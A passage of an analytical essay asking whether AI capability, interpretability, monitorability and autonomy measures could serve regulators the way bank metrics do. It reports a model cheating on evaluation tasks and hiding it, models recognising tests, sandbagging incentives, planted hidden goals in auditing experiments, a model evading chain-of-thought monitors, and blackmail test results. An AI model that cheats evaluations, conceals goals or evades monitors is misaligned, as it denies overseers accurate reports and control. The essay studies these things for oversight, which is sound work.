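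The relation was close to METR's assumption outside that range. The irregularity therefore matters mostly for comparing recent models with those of 2023 and 2024, or for scoring small models. It should matter much less for ranking today's leading models, where the shortage of long tasks is the larger concern.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data without treating these times as exact. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12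 hours could really be 5 hours or 28. ErnestScribbler used AI to write nearly all the code, so somebody should check the exact percentages before a regulator relies on them.

If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor as well, and the shares in the bank formula would stay the same. With a fixed threshold, the same error could push models over the line. The bank formula's relative score is, however, vulnerable to a single odd result such as Sol's.

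Replacing tasks also changes the unit of measurement. When METR moved to the larger set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR says that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Most of the new values lay within the old intervals, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But a bank's supervisor would not accept a 55% change in reported derivatives caused by an updated form, and a developer would be right to object if new tasks changed its model's horizon by that much.

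### The part that the harness plays

When METR changed its tasks, it also switched its software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. This let it compare the same models on the same tasks in two setups.

| Model (old task set) | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
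| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria. The other differences could be chance, even the large one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR repeated the comparison on the new tasks with three models and found almost no gap, with o3 at 116 minutes in one setup and 119 in the other. So the harness made some difference, though less than the choice of tasks and much less than the treatment of cheating.

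A modest difference in measured horizon can matter when a model's score is near the cutoff. In the bank formula, a model with a 10-hour horizon would score 133 points if its rivals' horizons totaled 40 hours. If its horizon fell by the same proportion as o3's did between Vivaria and Inspect, it would score 115, below the 130 needed for the list.

METR compared two general-purpose setups, and a harness that a developer had tuned for its own model might well make a larger difference. METR sometimes uses developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, when they suit a model better. It also suspects that the prompts in a harness affect how often a model cheats. If so, rewording the prompts could change the horizon of a model like Sol by many hours, because that horizon depends so much on the cheating.

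METR always tests a model together with a set of tools, some instructions and a limit on how much text the model may produce. The resulting time horizon measures the whole combination, so it is hard to attribute to the model alone. Anyone who later improves the tools or instructions can raise the horizon without changing the model.

A regulator could require everyone to use the same harness, which would make the results comparable but understate any model that works badly with it. Or it could use the best result anybody has achieved with the model. That would be closer to what the regulator wants to know, which is how much the model could do when used skillfully, but the score would depend on how hard people had tried. It would be odd to hold the developer responsible for every harness a customer might build, but if nobody is responsible for them, the score applies to a system that few people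 use.

The least bad choice is probably to designate models by their best result on a few well-known harnesses, and to publish that result with the name of the harness used. The regulator would have to repeat the test when a much better harness appeared.

### Effort, and models that recognise a test

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model's score will be too low if it fails because, for example, a tool is confusing or its text budget is too small. METR uses practice tasks and budget checks to try to catch such failures, but it can't prove that it has caught them all. A model's time horizon is therefore closer to a lower limit on what it can do, at least if METR has dealt with the cheating.

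Developers now have good commercial reasons to make their models look as capable as possible. If a high score brought extra duties, they would also have a reason to hold back. A developer could easily lower its model's measured time horizon by stopping its search for a better prompt. Nobody could show that it had done anything wrong, whereas a bank that shrinks its derivatives every December at least leaves a pattern in its filings.

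Outside evaluators only partly solve the problem. METR still depended on OpenAI for access to Sol, including a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's unedited written reasoning, and for a guide to setting up Codex. If a developer supplied less, its model would probably get a lower score.

The result may also depend on whether the model can distinguish a test from real work, because it might behave differently in the two. METR reported that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", meaning that Sol's reasoning often took account of its setting.

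This resembles window dressing, but a bank's managers do that deliberately. A model may pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. Fines and threats work on managers, but they can't change a habit that the developer hasn't noticed.

It is also unclear which way the habit would move the score. Window dressing always lowers a bank's number, but Sol's attention to the test environment seems to have accompanied attempts to beat the test, which would have raised its horizon if METR had counted them. METR didn't measure how much situational awareness changed Sol's results, so this is a reason for caution but not yet evidence that the horizon is wrong.

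METR found the model's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring because they were easy to see, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model behaved much better, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. It added that no test before release could settle the question, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

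The nearest equivalent to averaging a bank's amounts over the year would be to check a model's behaviour in records of everyday, real work that contains no sign of being a test.

### What outsiders can check

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results. Fithian and ErnestScribbler each used METR's tasks and results to find weaknesses that METR's own charts don't make obvious. Bank supervisors publish enough for outsiders to recalculate a score, and METR goes further by publishing enough for them to try a different method.

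However, many of METR's tasks are private, because a model that had seen them in training would have an unfair advantage. So outsiders can recalculate the curve but can't repeat all the runs or judge whether a particular task was fair. They also can't check the decisions METR's reviewers make about which runs flagged for cheating should count. Sol's result was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on those decisions.

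METR also evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of it. But it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A regulator that based developers' duties on time horizons would need evaluators who could publish without the developers' permission.

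### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, so a person or a model can start without knowing anything about the project. METR says the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

Results on the new open-ended tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but both depend on judgement, which is hard to train with automatic checks.

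Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation she writes for. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Companies that use agents heavily have begun to publish success rates from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If those estimates are right, the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI was probably two or three hours in October, well below 11.3 hours, the lowest figure METR found for Sol in June.

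Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single time horizon would not show these differences, and a regulator would probably care about some kinds of work far more than others.

The writer Ramez Naam strongly criticizes test-based horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using company data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

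Those longer figures are extrapolations from Epoch's index, and METR never measured them. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project well might finish up to ten times as fast. Even the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam is probably right that test horizons overstate what agents can do at work, but the size of the gap is much less certain than his title suggests.

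A constant gap wouldn't affect a relative score, and neither would a constant error in the human times. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures show that success depends heavily on the kind of task. A developer whose model does well on tidy programming problems would score higher than one whose model is better at messy work, even if the second model was more useful to someone who wanted to do harm.

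### Ability and freedom

METR's "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is by the hours it takes a person. METR says it does not measure how long an agent can run without help, though the name suggests this. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model might complete a 12-hour task in 3 hours.

METR also doesn't count a long series of short jobs as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide up the work. That is reasonable for measuring difficulty, but it would be a serious omission in a measure of autonomy. An agent that handles a thousand customer refunds overnight, unsupervised, needs only a short time horizon but has a great deal of freedom.

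The time horizon is a fairly good measure of how hard a software task a model can complete alone, if the evaluator reports the uncertainty interval, the harness and how it treated cheating. It doesn't measure how much freedom an agent has. The people who deploy the agent decide that, and they can change it quickly, for example by turning off a confirmation prompt.

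## Experiments on how much of a model can be explained

A time horizon gives some idea of what a model can finish alone, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does while working. For banks, the closest measure of a similar lack of understanding is the Level 3 figure. Accountants can produce it because they all apply the same classification rule to a complete list of assets.

Nobody has agreed on such a rule for the behaviour of AI models, or has a complete list of that behaviour to apply it to. Anyone measuring the interpretability gap therefore first has to choose what to take a percentage of. Researchers have tried the model's internal computation, a set of bad behaviours that colleagues planted, and the cases where a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

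### Reproducing the computation

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, each holding thousands of numbers, and then produces the next token. Individual neurons in these layers are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a very large dictionary of "features". Many features match something a person can name, such as Texas or a harmful request.

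Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built on this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what a model's neurons do to their input, then replaced the neurons with it. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the next token. They dropped the weak connections and grouped the remaining features by hand to produce a diagram of how the model got from the prompt to the token.

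*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and the diagram shows an intermediate step through Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. Their explanation of this one answer was good enough to predict the effect of the swap.

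The simplest measure of how much a transcoder captures is its reconstruction error, which is the squared gap between the neurons' real activity and the transcoder's imitation, divided by the squared size of the real activity. If the neurons output 3 and 4 and the transcoder outputs 3 and 3, the squared gap is 1, the squared size is 25, and the error is 4%. Ameisen and colleagues reached an error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer research model with 10 million features, and one of 21.7% on Haiku with 30 million features.

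Haiku may look about twice as opaque as the research model only because 30 million features are too few for it. The error fell as the researchers added features, so a developer that trained 100 million would probably report a smaller error for the same model.

The answer also depends on what counts as reproducing the model. These are four scores for transcoders with 10 million features, two of them from a single example prompt:

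| What the score counts | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Neuron activity that the transcoder reproduces | 88.5% |
| Inputs to the important parts of the diagram that come from features (one prompt) | 80% |
| Influence that runs from prompt to output through features alone (one prompt) | 61% |
| Next tokens that match when the replacement runs by itself | 50% |

The last figure is much lower than the first mostly because errors in one layer feed into the next. If each of 17 layers had a 96% chance of leaving the answer unchanged, the final answer would stay the same only half the time. The researchers also left out tokens that were easy for the original model, and including them would presumably have raised the match.

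When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add back the part of the model's computation that their explanation misses, labelled as error, so that the outputs match the model's exactly. This is sensible for research, but a developer that cited the exact match to a regulator would be counting the error as explained, although nobody can interpret it.

A developer could also raise its score by making the explanation longer. For one prompt, a diagram with 236 parts covered 87% of the important inputs, one with 55 parts covered 70%, and one with 27 parts, the only one that most people could follow, covered 58%.

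A replacement model can also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same features in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors but did no better on this test, and perhaps slightly worse. A developer could therefore spend a lot of money reducing reconstruction error without getting a more faithful explanation of the model.

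Some of the omissions matter for safety. The technique takes as given how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed the model picking the option marked as correct but not how it had identified that option. When the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled text, almost everything in the relevant part of the diagram was error. An auditor would most want an explanation for unusual input, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on it.

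*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a part of a model of a given size can reproduce the output of the whole. It finds that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely next words. This helps show how much of a model is at work on a given input, but even a small part of a large model may contain millions of numbers, and isolating it doesn't make it understandable.

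### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This may be the most informative number from Anthropic's circuit work, though it is the least precise. Unlike reconstruction error, it is a share of the model's behaviour that somebody understood, which is closer to the idea behind Level 3.

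The researchers chose the prompts and judged which explanations were satisfying. They stress that their published examples are success cases and say that even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A regulator could properly measure the share of prompts that can be explained by having a specialist study a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture of a prompt is usually clear within one or two hours, so 200 prompts would take about 400 hours at most. If 50 of them had a good explanation, the result would be 25%, give or take 6 percentage points.

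To make "good" less subjective, the regulator could require the specialist to predict how the answer would change under some interference, as with Dallas and Sacramento, and count only correct predictions. Somebody would still have to choose which prompts to sample. Most requests in a random sample of everyday use would be harmless, while a sample of dangerous requests would depend on which dangers the regulator had already thought of.

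### A small share with a large effect

All the measures based on reproducing activity assume that activity matters in proportion to its size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents strong evidence against this. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that looks for the internal pattern that makes a model more likely to use a particular word later. Together, these patterns make up a space called the J-space.

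In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the patterns are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed the most active ones, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero.

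Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the model's internal activity. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the internal pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder, which accounted for about 93%. Swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder, scaled to the same strength.

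A tool could in principle reproduce 90% of a model's activity but miss the part that does most of the reasoning. This percentage has the same weakness as the notional amount of a bank's derivatives, which counts short and long contracts alike.

The J-space isn't a clean measure either. The lens only finds concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that some of the structure it shows, such as the apparent lack of meaningful content in the first third of the layers, could come from the lens itself. They also don't claim that all of a model's strategic reasoning passes through the J-space. Their results show that small parts of a model can matter a great deal, but they don't give a regulator a complete list of those parts.

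### Looking for behaviour that somebody planted

Auditing experiments avoid the problem of weighting because the correct answer is known. One group of researchers trains a model to have a bad habit and hide it, and another group tries to identify it. The result is a success rate, such as 6 habits found out of 10.

Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that recommended bottled water, so it included both and concealed why. The researchers then tested whether human research teams could discover the model's goal, with or without access to its internals.

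They later set an AI agent the same challenge. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing. The agent solved the challenge in only 13% of runs under realistic conditions and, among other weaknesses, tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

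The model was the same in both cases, so the jump from 13% to 42% reflects a bigger effort by the auditors. Reporting either number as the model's opacity would make no sense.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal of this kind. If the audit finds such goals 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. An audit that finds them 90% of the time would lower it to about 1%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect that failing to find problems with their own method would be weak evidence of safety, because of the "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that matters.

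Testing auditors on one planted goal shows little about auditors in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers then had an AI investigator examine the models with 13 different sets of tools.

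The best tools relied on the model's answers to many varied prompts written by a second AI model, without looking inside the model being tested. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. Some of these tools produced accurate evidence when researchers tried them in isolation, but the investigator didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the useful parts, or drew the wrong conclusion. Better tools for explaining a model therefore don't necessarily improve audits.

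The investigator's success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator did better with models trained on made-up documents than with models trained on demonstrations, and worse when the researchers had trained the model harder not to confess. A regulator who tested auditors only on the easier models would overestimate the auditors' ability, and nobody knows which method's results are more like the unwanted behaviour that models learn by accident.

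Planting a behavior in a model can make the test easier, because the modified model can be compared with a version that lacks the behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two ways of comparing a modified model with a reference version and evaluates them on AuditBench. One relies on the finding that the changes from further training are concentrated in a small part of the difference between the two versions. This is a promising way to audit a developer's updates, since the developer has the earlier version. But when a habit forms gradually during a model's original training, there is no clear earlier version without it to use for comparison.

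### What the written reasoning gives away

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is much easier to read than a diagram of features. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can use the chain of thought to tell what the model is doing. The reader is usually another AI model, because there is far too much text for people to read.

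In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure monitorability with two scores. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to arrive at the same output. A language model assigns both scores using a standard prompt, which the researchers published in full. To test the scores, they deliberately damaged the reasoning, and the scores fell. Several leading models scored high.

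These scores describe how readable the reasoning is by default, and the researchers present them as a complement to tests in which someone pushes the model to be evasive. High coverage also doesn't prove that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. A reader who followed those steps would reach the same answer, so the reasoning could score well on coverage even though it was made up.

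OpenAI's measure is closer to what a supervisor wants to know. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted at length in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines a fall in monitorability as a decrease in how much incriminating information the model's chain of thought contains about its misbehaviour. Measuring this requires cases in which the evaluators already know the model misbehaved, so this too is a test with a known answer. If a model misbehaves in 100 runs and a monitor catches 80 of them from the reasoning, the detection rate is 80%. The rate is of little use without the number of false alarms, because a monitor that flags every run would catch all 100.

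OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says its evidence for this comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

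However, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The system card calls the drop a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and finds Astra significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. The result is therefore a curve across output lengths, and a regulator would have to choose a length to get a single number.

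A fall in monitorability also makes other safety figures harder to interpret. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That could mean that Astra behaves better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest. But Astra would also receive half as many flags if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor, relying on written reasoning, caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's.

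There is good reason to think that written reasoning does reveal some of a model's actual reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on maths problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the writing holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. On this view, a model that can do more work internally before writing each word has less need to write out its reasoning.

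This is why Astra's design worried several safety experts. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

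### The method or the model

A sceptic could say that all these numbers measure the researchers' tools. On the same model and prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence with one kind of transcoder and 37% with another. A bank supervisor would not accept a valuation rule under which two accountants could differ this much on how observable the same asset was.

Gurnee and colleagues found an even starker contrast between the two lenses when they tried both on the model that secretly caters to its scoring programs. With the Jacobian lens, the words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 in the model's internal activity, even on ordinary prompts such as a multiplication question, and never in a version without the hidden goal. Neither word appeared with an older method, the logit lens, so an auditor using it would have found nothing suspicious there.

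The usual reply is that planted behaviours show whether a tool works, because the researchers know what is there. Without a known answer, nobody could tell whether the tool was discovering things or making them up. By this reasoning, the Jacobian lens is better at this task than the logit lens because it found traces of a real goal that the logit lens missed.

The reply is right about comparing tools, but it doesn't justify giving each model a score. A test in which somebody plants something in a model shows only how well auditors find what was planted. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which two words to look for, whereas an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to pick the relevant words out of long lists at every layer and position.

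A regulator could narrow the gap by having a third party plant several behaviours in copies of the developer's own model. The auditors would receive these copies mixed with clean ones, without knowing which were clean, and would have the same tools and time as in the real audit. Their success rate would apply to this team and this model, and the clean copies would show how often they raised false alarms. But the result would be imprecise unless there were many copies. If the auditors found 15 behaviours out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 53% to 89%.

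The clean copies might also behave better than usual because they recognise the setting. In a test designed to tempt it into blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180. It still refused in the great majority of runs, so suspecting a test doesn't fully explain its good behaviour, but an audit of the unaltered model would have recorded no blackmail attempts.

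### The four tests

| Measure | Fixed unit? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to move without real change? | Does it track what it stands for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computation reproduced | No; several percentages for one model | On models with public weights | No; a bigger dictionary or longer diagram is enough | Poorly, since small parts can matter most |
| Success at finding planted behaviours | Yes, if the auditors' time and tools are fixed | Yes, with the public test models | Fairly, if a third party does the planting | Well for the auditors' skill, indirectly for the model |
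| Monitorability of written reasoning | Not yet; it depends on the monitor, the cases and the length | Only if the developer shares the full reasoning | Doubtful; reasoning can look clearer without being truer | Best of the three for everyday supervision, while models reason in writing |

Outsiders can repeat some of this work. Anthropic (2025) released its circuit-tracing tools for use on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar release for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models and their investigator. But outsiders can't run the same tools on the internals of Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so they have to trust the developer's reported results for the models a regulator would care about most.

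Attaching legal duties to the interpretability gap could also encourage developers to improve their scores without making their models easier to supervise. A bank that sells its Level 3 assets becomes easier to value, but a developer that trained its model to write harmless-looking reasoning would get a better monitorability score from a careless evaluator while making the model harder to supervise.

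The safest use of these numbers is probably to compare successive models from the same developer. OpenAI's statement about Astra is more convincing as a comparison with Sol than as an absolute score, because any bias in the tests is likely to affect both models similarly. A regulator could require each developer to repeat a fixed set of monitorability tests on every new model and explain any large drop. OpenAI reported its drop voluntarily, when it faced no capital charge or equivalent for doing so.

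## Records of the tools and freedom that deployed agents have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few studies that use records of real work to examine how much freedom people give their agents. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from beginning to end. It also covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that Claude made for other companies that use it through Anthropic's public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

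### Unattended work, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic measured unattended work in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic also counted how often users let the agent act without step-by-step approval, and how often they interrupted it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds, with little change over several months |
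| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% among users with about 10 sessions, around 9% among experienced users |

The longest turns suggest that agents gained a lot of freedom that autumn, but a regulator who looked at the median turn would conclude that nothing had changed. Anthropic focuses more on the longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses. Their length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so users' trust and the product's design probably mattered as well as the model's ability.

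The length of a turn can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's freedom. Anthropic offers a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take 18 minutes in fast mode, with no change in how closely the agent is supervised.

The rate of automatic approval is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it depends on the mix of new and experienced users. Suppose that new users account for half of all sessions and approve automatically in 20% of them, while experienced users do so in 40% of theirs. The overall rate is 30%. If more new users then join and double the total number of sessions, the rate falls to 25%, though nobody has become more careful. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. A developer could also change the rate by changing the default setting, which currently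 makes users approve each action.

The interruption rate is the hardest to interpret. Experienced users approve automatically more often and interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. But Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. A regulator couldn't tell from the rate alone whether supervision had improved or the agent had got worse.

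Anthropic asked Claude to judge each of the other companies' tool calls from the text around it. Claude estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, which would be about 8,000 calls in the sample. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

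Anthropic checked some of these judgements by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that one was, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Groups of calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while groups that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. A financial regulator might well consider the trading riskier. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with each other. It also can't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

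Anthropic measured its own product and used its own model, Claude, as the judge. It published the instructions it gave Claude, but outsiders can't see the sessions, and privacy rules kept even Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data. The company also concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, since experienced users supervise in other ways. That may be right, but Anthropic sells an agent and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, so the company can collect such data regularly, but a regulator would still need someone else to check the data.

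### Counting public tools

An agent's tools are easier to count than its freedom is to measure. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, for example to search a company's files or send a payment.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers. The UK's AI Security Institute, where Stein works, developed the count in a collaboration with the Bank of England. He searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and a registry of MCP servers, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that weren't working servers and to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance.

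Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. They make up only 36% of published tools, so the mix of published tools differs considerably from the mix people install. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

To check the sorting, 14 people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Six experts agreed with Claude 72% of the time on whether a tool is narrow or general-purpose. The split between reading and acting is therefore more reliable for a regulator to use than the split between narrow and general-purpose tools.

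The trend is less certain than the counts. Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the servers. A download means that somebody installed a server, perhaps on a temporary machine that needs a fresh copy every day, and nobody knows how often agents used it. He also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine tools for reading and one for acting would therefore add nine times as much to the reading total as to the acting total, even if everyone installed it for the acting tool. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

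Payment tools are one example of what a financial regulator could monitor. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold in the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall.

The method may not stay useful. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If agents begin to write their own tools whenever they need one, a list of public tools will show little about what agents can do.

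### Ways to weight a tool

A plain count of tools has the same flaw as the notional amount, because it treats very unequal items alike. An agent with ten tools for reading calendars would score ten times as high as an agent with one tool for moving a company's money.

A regulator could weight each tool by what it permits, whether anyone can undo the result, and how far a single use reaches. Suppose a tool that changes something counts 3 times as much as one that only reads, an irreversible action 5 times as much as a reversible one, and a tool that reaches a whole company 4 times as much as one that reaches a single account. The payment tool then scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, while the ten calendars together score 10. If all three factors were 2, the payment tool would score 8, and the calendars would again score higher.

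Some evidence exists for each factor. The split between reading and acting is a usable first measure of permission, and Anthropic has shown that a model can at least estimate reversibility. Reach is harder to measure. Stein approximated the stakes of a tool with an American survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. But a tool for a high-stakes occupation often does a minor part of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

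Even good weights wouldn't capture the risk of combining tools. An agent that can read private email but can't send anything is fairly safe, and so is one that can send messages but has nothing private to read. An agent with both tools can leak the email, and adding two modest weights wouldn't reflect that risk.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to assess for risk. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk, whereas a browser can download a harmless file or malware. What a general-purpose tool can do depends mostly on the account it runs under. An MCP server on a user's own computer "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that employees install without permission. The same server might therefore let a database administrator's agent delete company records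 that an intern's agent could not.

Measuring the limits on an agent's account would probably be better than measuring its tools. For payments, a company could report the most an agent can transfer without approval, such as EUR 500 a day. That figure has a unit, an auditor could check it against the bank's settings, and a company can lower it only by restricting the agent. But deleting files or publishing private data has no similar unit.

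### Scales of autonomy

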